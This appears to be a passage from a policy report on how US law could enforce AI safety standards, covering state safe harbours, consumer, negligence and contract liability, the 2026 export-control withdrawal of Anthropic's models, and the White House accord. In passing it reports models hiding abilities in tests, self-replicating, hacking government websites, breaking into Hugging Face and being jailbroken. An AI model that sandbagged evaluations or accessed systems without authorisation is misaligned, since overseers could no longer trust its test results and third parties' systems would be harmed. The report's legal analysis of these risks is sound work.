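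An incomplete standard makes the problem worse, because a company could follow AI 600-1 without checking whether its models copy themselves or hide their abilities in tests. Texas also accepts any other "recognized" framework, whereas Colorado's 2024 act required alternatives to be as strict as NIST's.

Supporters reply that following a voluntary standard costs money, and that many companies will not do it unless they get something in return. Fryc adds that no company can design a programme that anticipates every detail of the laws of fifty states, and that regulators have a reason to extend good faith to a company with documented good governance. Records are useful for more than the company's defence, because a company that claims to have followed a standard has to produce evidence, which investigators can check against what its staff did.

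There is little evidence about which effect is stronger, because the Texas law is less than a year old and Colorado's defence never applied. The Texas defence probably does little good or harm, since companies can qualify through testing or feedback without following any standard. The objection is more serious for the bills that Fryc describes in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, which would protect developers from product liability lawsuits if they tested their systems in line with "industry best practices" and gave the attorney general a data sheet. An injured person could lose a claim because the developer had done what its competitors usually do.

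A safe harbour is easier to justify when the standard behind it specifies tests and results. One Illinois bill instead borrowed stricter rules from abroad. It would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant with certain duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. European officials would then supervise the code of practice that the developer relied on in Illinois.

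### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption, and some members of Congress want to use it to replace state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so whether those laws survive depends on the courts or on new legislation.

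When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the template shared by California, New York and Illinois as an emerging national standard in practice. A developer that sells the same model everywhere has good reason to write one framework that satisfies all three states.

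California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government body. A federal agency could therefore exempt one company from part of the act through the terms of a contract, without a vote in Congress.

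## Enforcement through consumer law, negligence and government contracts

Most American states have no AI law that lets officials fine a developer for skipping a weapons test it promised to run, but older laws may still apply. Consumer and investor protection laws punish false claims, including false claims to follow a standard. In a negligence lawsuit, an injured person can use a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A government agency can also write a standard into a contract, and a supplier that ignores it may have to repay money.

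| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Remedy | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving customers | The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | A claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important | Court or agency orders, refunds and, in some cases, penalties | Not for officials, but usually for customers |
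| Deceiving investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission and investors | A false or misleading statement about something important, usually made knowingly or recklessly | Penalties, or damages for investors | Not for the commission, but investors must have lost money |
| Negligence | Injured people and their families, and sometimes a state | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and damage that resulted from it | Damages | Yes, with rare exceptions |
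| Government contract | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower on the government's behalf | A knowingly false claim for payment, on a point that mattered to the government | Up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim | No |

The last column matters most for CBRN misuse and loss of control, because compensation after a catastrophe would come too late for most of the victims.

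### False claims to customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, does not have to show that a company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money to prove deception. State laws are often similar. Florida's covers any statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. These laws apply to deception by the company, so a developer does not break them just because its model hides its abilities in a test. It might break them if it knows the model does this and advertises it as honest.

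A company that publicly claims to follow a voluntary standard takes on legal risk in the United States, as it does in China. The clearest precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) privacy cases. Privacy Shield was a voluntary framework for moving personal data from the European Union to the United States. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield or the framework before it. It did not need to show that anyone's data had leaked. The FTC does not appear to have brought a similar case over an AI safety standard.

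The FTC's AI settlements are mostly about how well products work. Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said that tests on general text showed 53% accuracy. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) explains that Workado claimed to have developed the tool with a broad range of material such as blog posts, but the underlying model was trained mainly on academic writing. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, the settlement requires Workado to have "competent and reliable" evidence for any claim about effectiveness, keep that evidence, email its customers about the case and send the FTC four annual reports. Workado paid no fine, but the FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order.

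A developer under such an order could not say that it tests every model for weapons risks unless it had the results on file.

Other AI settlements have required payment, though sometimes less than the full judgment. Air AI, which sold business opportunities with exaggerated promises of income, agreed to an $18 million judgment. The FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay, and required $50,000. Three companies that sold an "Active Listening" advertising service agreed to pay a total of $930,000. They had told advertisers that the service used conversations picked up by people's devices, but they were reselling email lists. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FTC is willing to act in such cases when the customers are businesses.

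The FTC has become less willing to act against AI tools themselves. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing service that people could use to produce fake reviews. It concluded that a tool is not illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. By the same reasoning, the FTC would probably not act against a model only because it could help someone make a weapon. It could still act if the developer lied about the model's safeguards.

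In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on inaccurate AI output. DiResta explains that wrong answers alone would not break the law, but a company could break it by misstating how often its system is wrong or by designing the system to pursue aims that users would not expect. The company could avoid the second violation by disclosing those aims clearly, not in fine print.

Investors have similar protection. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. The commission could bring the same kind of charge against a developer that told investors it followed NIST's guidance when it did not. Investors who sue have a harder task than the commission because they must show that the false statement caused their losses.

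In both consumer and investor cases, companies often argue in their defense that a statement was "puffery", the courts' term for a statement too vague for anyone to rely on. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, while a court can check the claim "we met every requirement of this standard". Consumer law is therefore easiest to enforce against companies that make precise promises, which gives developers a reason to be vague, as SB 53 also does.

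### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is trying to use consumer law against both vague and precise promises. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Among other things, he alleges that OpenAI falsely presented safety as a core part of its mission and falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately while undermining safety for profit.

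Two of Florida's allegations concern specific commitments. The state says OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working to control highly capable AI, but gave it only 1% to 2%, mostly on its oldest machines. It also says OpenAI rushed out its model GPT-4o a day before a Google release, after one week of safety evaluation instead of months. According to the Florida Attorney General, OpenAI's own safety framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified experts and outside auditors.

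Neither allegation is certain to succeed. The promise about computing power includes a number, so a court could check whether OpenAI kept it, but Florida takes its figures from a magazine article and would have to prove them. Florida would also have to convince the court that a promise about research mattered to people deciding whether to use a chatbot. OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk, so it can argue that the framework's rule for high-risk systems did not apply.

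Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per violation if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion. A court is unlikely to impose that much, but even a small fraction of it would exceed the $1 million maximum for a violation of California's SB 53.

OpenAI and the state first argued about which court should hear the case. In September a federal judge returned it to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state cited as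 evidence the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites.

The motion also argues against OpenAI by citing Altman's earlier public support for slowing down AI development. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December.

### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

Negligence is injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. The standard of care is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable person or company in the circumstances. A jury usually decides whether the defendant met it, and a published standard can help the jury decide.

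Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), in which a South Carolina court described industry standards as often "highly probative", or strong evidence. A child had broken her leg on a school playground. The trial judge did not let the jury hear about playground guidelines from a federal agency and a private standards body, because the school had no legal duty to follow them. The appeals court ordered a new trial, saying the jury should have heard about them. Those guidelines were voluntary, and NIST's AI guidance has much the same status.

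Following a standard does not excuse a defendant, however. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them back to port. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer could likewise be held liable if it followed NIST's AI 600-1 in full but ignored a cheap, well-known test for self-replication that the profile leaves out.

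Departing from a voluntary standard does not prove negligence. The developer can argue that the standard was out of date, that its own method was better, or that following the standard would not have prevented the injury. For example, a company's failure to write the test plan NIST suggests did not cause an injury if the plan would not have uncovered the danger.

Standards also matter for punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Courts have tended to treat compliance with industry standards as a sign of good faith, but Fryc lists three exceptions: a manufacturer that followed the standards but resisted safer designs to save money, one that knew about a remaining danger and did not warn people, and one that knowingly endangered them. The second exception is especially relevant to AI developers, because many publish test results that describe their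 models' remaining dangers. Those publications could serve as warnings, but they could also prove what the company knew.

In many product cases the injured person can instead rely on strict liability, which makes a company responsible for a defective product even if it took care. Most US courts also accept industry standards as evidence in these cases. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and so product liability rules do not apply. But in May 2025 another federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

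### What the current lawsuits rely on

People suing AI companies appear to rely much more on the companies' own documents than on national standards. Those documents are usually more specific, and a company would find it hard to argue that its own rules are unreasonable.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sue OpenAI for strict liability and negligence. They allege that the company weakened its published rules on how its models should handle conversations about suicide. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in another lawsuit accuses OpenAI of removing safety measures it had earlier considered essential and of failing to warn people that its systems can behave deceptively.

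After a gunman attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, families sued OpenAI, and their lawyers are relying on what the company's own monitoring found. Edelson (2026), the law firm that filed the first seven lawsuits, says an automated system flagged the attacker's account in June 2025. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports thirty more complaints in September from people who were at the scene. A standard specifying when a company must report a threat to the police would give the court a benchmark for OpenAI's conduct. Without one, the two sides will have to argue over what a reasonable company would have done with the warning.

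The plaintiff in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a separate claim for "negligent undertaking". Under this doctrine, someone who volunteers to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly, typically if others relied on the protection or the carelessness increased the danger. The doctrine could fit developers' safety frameworks well. A company that announces it will check every model for help with weapons may lead a government or a business customer to skip its own checks. If the company then fails to do the checks, an injured person could argue that its promise made the situation worse. Florida makes a related argument in its own negligence claim, alleging that OpenAI assumed its duties voluntarily.

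A good objection to using a company's own rules in this way is that a developer with strict rules that it occasionally breaks may still be safer than one with lax rules that it always keeps. Partly for this reason, American courts generally treat a breach of internal rules as, at most, evidence of negligence, not proof. A national standard would be fairer because it would apply the same measure to every developer.

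Proving that the company caused the harm may be the hardest part. In the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot. A developer would surely make the same argument about a terrorist who used its model to make a weapon. The victims would have to show that the attack was foreseeable and that the model's help made a real difference. Researchers try to measure that difference in uplift trials.

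### From guidance to contract: SP 800-171

Government contracts have made NIST guidance enforceable before. In 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Defense Department then put it into a standard contract clause, which gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply.

National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provides logistics services to the Navy, assessed itself and submitted a perfect score of 110. Government auditors scored it at −170 in 2024. The lowest possible score is −203, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*. Assessors start at 110 and subtract one, three or five points for most missing requirements, so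 LOGZONE had lost 280 of a possible 313 points.

The government can recover money in such cases under the False Claims Act, a Civil War law that punishes fraud by suppliers. A contractor makes a false claim if it asks for payment while knowingly hiding a serious breach of the contract. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Another article in National Law Review explains that the invoices can become the basis for liability. According to the Justice Department, LOGZONE's alleged failures affected two Navy contracts between May 2021 and March 2025. If the company had sent one invoice a month for each contract, it would have sent 94. At the minimum penalty of about $14,000 each, the penalties alone would have come to about $1.3 million, more than twice what the company paid to settle.

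The table shows four recent settlements. Details of the other three come from Mondaq, Arnold & Porter's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (2025) and Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.

| Announced | Company | Amount | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant Capital Partners | $1.75 million | Missing SP 800-171 controls from 2018 to 2020 |
| December 2025 | Swiss Automation | About $420,000 | Poor protection for technical drawings of parts |
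| June 2026 | LOGZONE | $507,144 | Missing SP 800-171 controls on two Navy contracts |
| September 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace | $2,042,518 | A business unit did not meet a defence contract's cybersecurity requirements |

These cases ended in settlements, without a court finding that the companies broke the law. But they show that a supplier can have to pay a settlement for ignoring a standard even if no other harm occurs. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* reports that a false certification can create liability without a cyberattack or data breach, and that whistleblowers increasingly drive enforcement. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, which gives engineers a strong reason to report a false score. The LOGZONE case instead began with the government audit.

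The Defense Department eventually decided it could not rely on contractors' own scores. Its certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), began to appear in contracts in November 2025 and is being phased in over three years. Some contractors may still assess themselves, but many that handle sensitive information will need an outside assessor to check all 110 requirements. The move from voluntary guidance to certification took about ten years.

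The clause also shows the difficulty of citing a standard without specifying an edition. It originally required contractors to follow whichever edition of SP 800-171 was current when the government invited bids. In May 2024, just before NIST published a substantially revised edition, the Defense Department told its contracting officers to keep using the existing one. Otherwise, contractors would have had to meet new requirements before the certification programme was ready to assess them.

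### AI terms in federal contracts

No federal contract clause appears to make AI safety standards binding, as the defence clause did for cybersecurity standards. An agency can ask a supplier to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in an individual contract, but no government-wide clause appears to require the framework or its generative AI profile. Companies that sell chatbots to agencies as a cloud service must meet NIST's general security controls through an approval programme called FedRAMP. Those controls protect the service from intruders but do not test what the model will help a user do.

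The main government-wide contract terms written specifically for AI models concern accuracy and political bias. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", and in December the White House budget office told agencies how to put them into contracts. The first principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to acknowledge uncertainty, and the second requires them to be politically neutral. The first is related to deception, but it covers answers to users, not models that hide their abilities from evaluators. Neither principle covers self-replication or CBRN misuse.

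The Defense Department is likely to take the next step. In December 2025 Congress told it to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to write that framework into its procurement rules, possibly as an extension of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program for contractors. The framework could protect model weights from theft, but it would not by itself require developers to test for dangerous abilities.

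Copying the SP 800-171 method for AI safety would be difficult, because an assessor can check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication but has no agreed way to score most of the suggestions in AI 600-1. A useful contract clause would have to name a test. If an agency's contract required the supplier to run a specified weapons test on every new model, and the supplier falsely certified that it had done so, the Justice Department could sue for up to three times the government's loss. The supplier's best defence might be that the requirement was not important to the agency. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government keeps paying a contractor despite knowing about a violation, this is strong evidence for that defence.

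A contract term also binds only companies that accept the contract. A developer that earns nearly all its money from sales to the public could refuse the contract, and an agency that urgently wants the best model may drop the term.

### Acting before a catastrophe

Negligence law has one advantage over China's filing procedure and the EU's AI Act in that it also covers models a company has not released. If an internal model escaped and damaged another company's computers, the victim could sue. Small incidents like this could make developers more careful about loss of control before a large one occurs.

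Negligence law deters catastrophes much less, relative to their size, than smaller harms, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. If an attack with an AI-designed pathogen caused $2 trillion in damage, a developer worth $500 billion could pay at most a quarter of it. Liability for the rest would give the developer no additional reason for caution.

Some plaintiffs are now asking courts to prevent harm before it occurs. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), one of the groups presents the suit as a way to prevent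 the spread of biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The groups are relying on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five such practices, including developing artificial general intelligence and systems that improve themselves. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

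Two features of the law will make the case difficult. First, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, so the groups cannot sue merely because they fear a disaster. California's Supreme Court has allowed an organisation to count the resources it diverted to fight a practice as a loss, which may help them. Second, the groups must explain why the practices are unlawful. A claim of this type usually relies on a violation of another law, and it is far from obvious which existing law prohibits a company from training a model that can improve itself.

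Uthmeier does not have to show a loss of his own in Florida, but if the judge orders OpenAI not to develop models without independent safety guardrails, someone will still have to decide which guardrails are good enough. The judge could use a national standard with a test for loss of control to decide, but no existing national standard has one.

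## Federal pressure on US frontier developers without a binding rule

No federal law requires American developers to let the government test a frontier model before release. In 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless got leading companies to provide early access to models, delay a launch and publicly promise outside audits. Part of its influence came from laws Congress had passed for other purposes, especially export controls.

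A voluntary request has practical force if the government could hurt the company in some other way. Officials do not have to threaten anything if the company remembers the government hurting a competitor.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

Voluntary testing was already common. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

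In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

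The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

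The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also gives nobody a right that a court could enforce against the government. Its testing provisions concern cyberattacks and do not mention CBRN misuse or loss of control.

Ten days later the Commerce Department took the much more forceful step of ordering Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released with safeguards for public use. There were reports that users could get around the safeguards to prepare cyberattacks. The department used its export control powers to issue the order and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). Anthropic disabled access to the model.

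Export controls exist mainly to keep weapons and militarily useful technology out of foreign hands. But giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Anthropic probably could not sort its users by nationality in an hour and a half, so Americans lost access to the model too, even though the order was about foreigners. The department applied the controls to Mythos as well. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days.

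On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

OpenAI had good reason to agree even if it had no legal duty to. Suppose a developer thinks that agreeing would delay its launch by 12 days and that refusing would carry a one in five chance of a 90-day ban. Refusing would then delay the launch by 18 days on average, so the developer does better to agree.

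### The August testing framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as assessments of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. On 4 August officials presented the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

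The administration did not publish the details. Only participating companies may see them, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Outsiders therefore do not know what score makes a model "covered", or what officials do when a covered model performs alarmingly well.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Unlike the testing framework, the accord is public. Its text, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, fits on one page.

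Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises four "layers" of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
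- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else

On CBRN misuse, the companies promise to monitor "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The list omits radiological and nuclear weapons, although the word "like" could include them. The accord does not specify a test for weapons-related capabilities or how much dangerous help a model may give before the company must hold the model back.

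In the accord's main provision on loss of control, the signatories promise to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording to incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached outside systems during tests. The accord does not mention self-replication, but a model that copied itself to someone else's computer would almost certainly violate this provision. The accord does not mention deception either. A company could treat deception as part of alignment, but would have to decide for itself what to look for.

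The accord has an advantage over China's filing procedure because it covers training as well as deployment, so a company that keeps its promise will monitor a model before anyone outside the company can use it.

### Auditors by December, standards by January

The accord itself had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House task force on AI, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed deadlines with the companies. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI, its AI business. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) is the source for the dates below.

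| What each company has agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have independent board members review its compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

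Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies may also hire them a month before the minimum standards exist. An auditor that starts early could help a company write better standards, but the auditor would then be checking its own advice.

The standards are "internal", so each company apparently sets its own, but the accord provides for regular meetings where the companies will work out shared standards and best practices. Until they do, six auditors could each approve a different level of protection against the same weapons risk.

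Each company chooses its auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. Government officials have no role in the audits, and the accord does not call for anyone to publish the findings. Illinois, by contrast, will legally require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028.

### What follows a breach

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Asked about misuse of the models, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could respond, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission.

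That omission is notable because the commission is the federal agency best placed to act on a broken promise. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the commission or a state attorney general could treat the statement as deceptive. The accord's controls can also become binding through California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, including any controls it copies from the accord.

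People harmed by a breach can also sue under older laws. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI, under California's computer intrusion law, over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs do not need the accord to sue, but a company's signed promise to prevent such intrusions could help them show that it knew about the danger.

A company might fear the administration's reaction to a breach more than any of these lawsuits. The accord does not link a breach to export controls, but every signatory knows how quickly the Commerce Department acted in June.

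### The argument that this is licensing

A licensing system lets a government decide who may do something and stop everyone else. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the administration now has a "de facto" licensing system for frontier models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the argument at greater length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

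Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it. In his view, the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos is an implicit threat to any company that considers declining. He cites OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later as evidence.

Some people on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, described the June order as an involuntary approval system in practice. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, was more restrained but observed that an order "voluntary in form" had created a substantial system for government review.

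The evidence is strong for June and July and thinner afterwards. In one case the government removed a model after its release, and in the other a company delayed a launch on request. Neither case shows that a company must now obtain approval for every new model, and there is no known penalty for releasing one without asking. But the pressure can work even if companies are not certain they need permission, as long as they think it unwise to go ahead without it.

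### The case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments point to how quickly AI changes. A company can adopt a better test as soon as researchers find one, while Congress may take years to amend a statute. In May, Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that rigid rules could stifle AI before people fully understood its benefits.

Cooperation may also give officials better information, because a company that trusts the testers can show them unfinished work that it might keep from a regulator. The James Madison Institute argues that the government can achieve its aims through CAISI's voluntary testing, and that coercive powers would let officials hold models "hostage for political concessions".

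In October, Londoño (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the September commitment was "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but left questions about frontier AI unanswered. He viewed the August framework much less favourably, complaining in the Cato Institute's *Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone* that the White House had overlooked the basic question of what its testing was meant to achieve.

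Conner and Londoño therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Conner mainly criticizes secret testing backed by export controls, while Londoño praises a public promise by companies to check themselves, so one can accept both arguments. But the same administration runs both arrangements with largely the same companies, which makes it hard to know how freely the companies signed the accord.

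### Predictability and equal treatment

A company can plan around a strict rule if it knows the rule, but in June Anthropic had no published limit to compare Fable with. The reported reason for the directive was that users could get past the model's safeguards. That would not have distinguished Fable from its competitors, because the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. If being vulnerable to jailbreaks were enough to justify withdrawal, the government could have any of those systems withdrawn.

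Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, since officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they now needed. The August framework may have helped participants by giving them a procedure, but the order behind it does not promise that a model that has completed the tests will avoid export controls.

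The accord is more predictable partly because it is public and has dates, but also because it requires so little. For example, a company can be sure of meeting the deadline for hiring an auditor, whatever the auditor later finds.

Anthropic had to withdraw its models, while OpenAI had to delay one. The difference may be because Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. But there are also grounds to suspect unequal treatment, because the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February and had labelled it a supply-chain risk, using a power meant to protect the military from unreliable suppliers. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too, but he worries that nobody outside can tell a security decision from a political one.

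Large companies also had more influence over the rules. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, officials sent a draft of the testing framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the arrangement. Start-ups cannot prepare for a framework they cannot read, and may discover only late in development that their models are covered.

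The choice of trusted partners also creates inequality among customers. Conner gives the example of an administration that lets the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, use a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it.

The accord treats its signatories alike, but Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. It also does not cover Chinese developers, whose downloadable models American companies can use without any of the four layers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restricting American models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad.

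### Secrecy and the courts

Keeping some of the testing secret is reasonable, because published hacking tests could teach attackers useful techniques and developers could train their models to pass them. But these risks do not justify hiding which models are covered, how long a review lasts or how a company can object. China does not show filing applicants its officials' own test questions, but it publishes the standard they have to prepare for.

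Advocacy groups made a similar request in September in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner listed open questions about it, including whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The answer could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which depends on developers for early access.

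According to an analysis in the online journal Just Security, the June order cites no statute that would allow licensing, and courts would quickly stop a permit system without one. This protects companies from an openly mandatory scheme but does little about a voluntary one, because a company that delays a launch at the government's request has no order to challenge.

Anthropic did receive an order, but companies have unusually few ways to contest one under export law. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but a 19-day ban would probably end before a court reached a full judgment.

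One constitutional argument a developer could make against federal pressure is that it violates freedom of speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views they dislike. A developer would have to show that releasing a model is speech and that officials objected to the views expressed, not the model's hacking skills. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway.

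The accord gives courts even less to review, because the government has not ordered anything and the public has no right to demand that the companies keep their commitments.

### Proposals for a federal statute

The signatories accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The proposals for going further differ mainly in who would set the limits and who could stop a model.

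In June, Google proposed an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in July. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy), he modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

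Most brokers that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. An AI body would have similar force only if Congress made membership compulsory. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposes requiring government approval of private auditors and letting the government step in when they fail.

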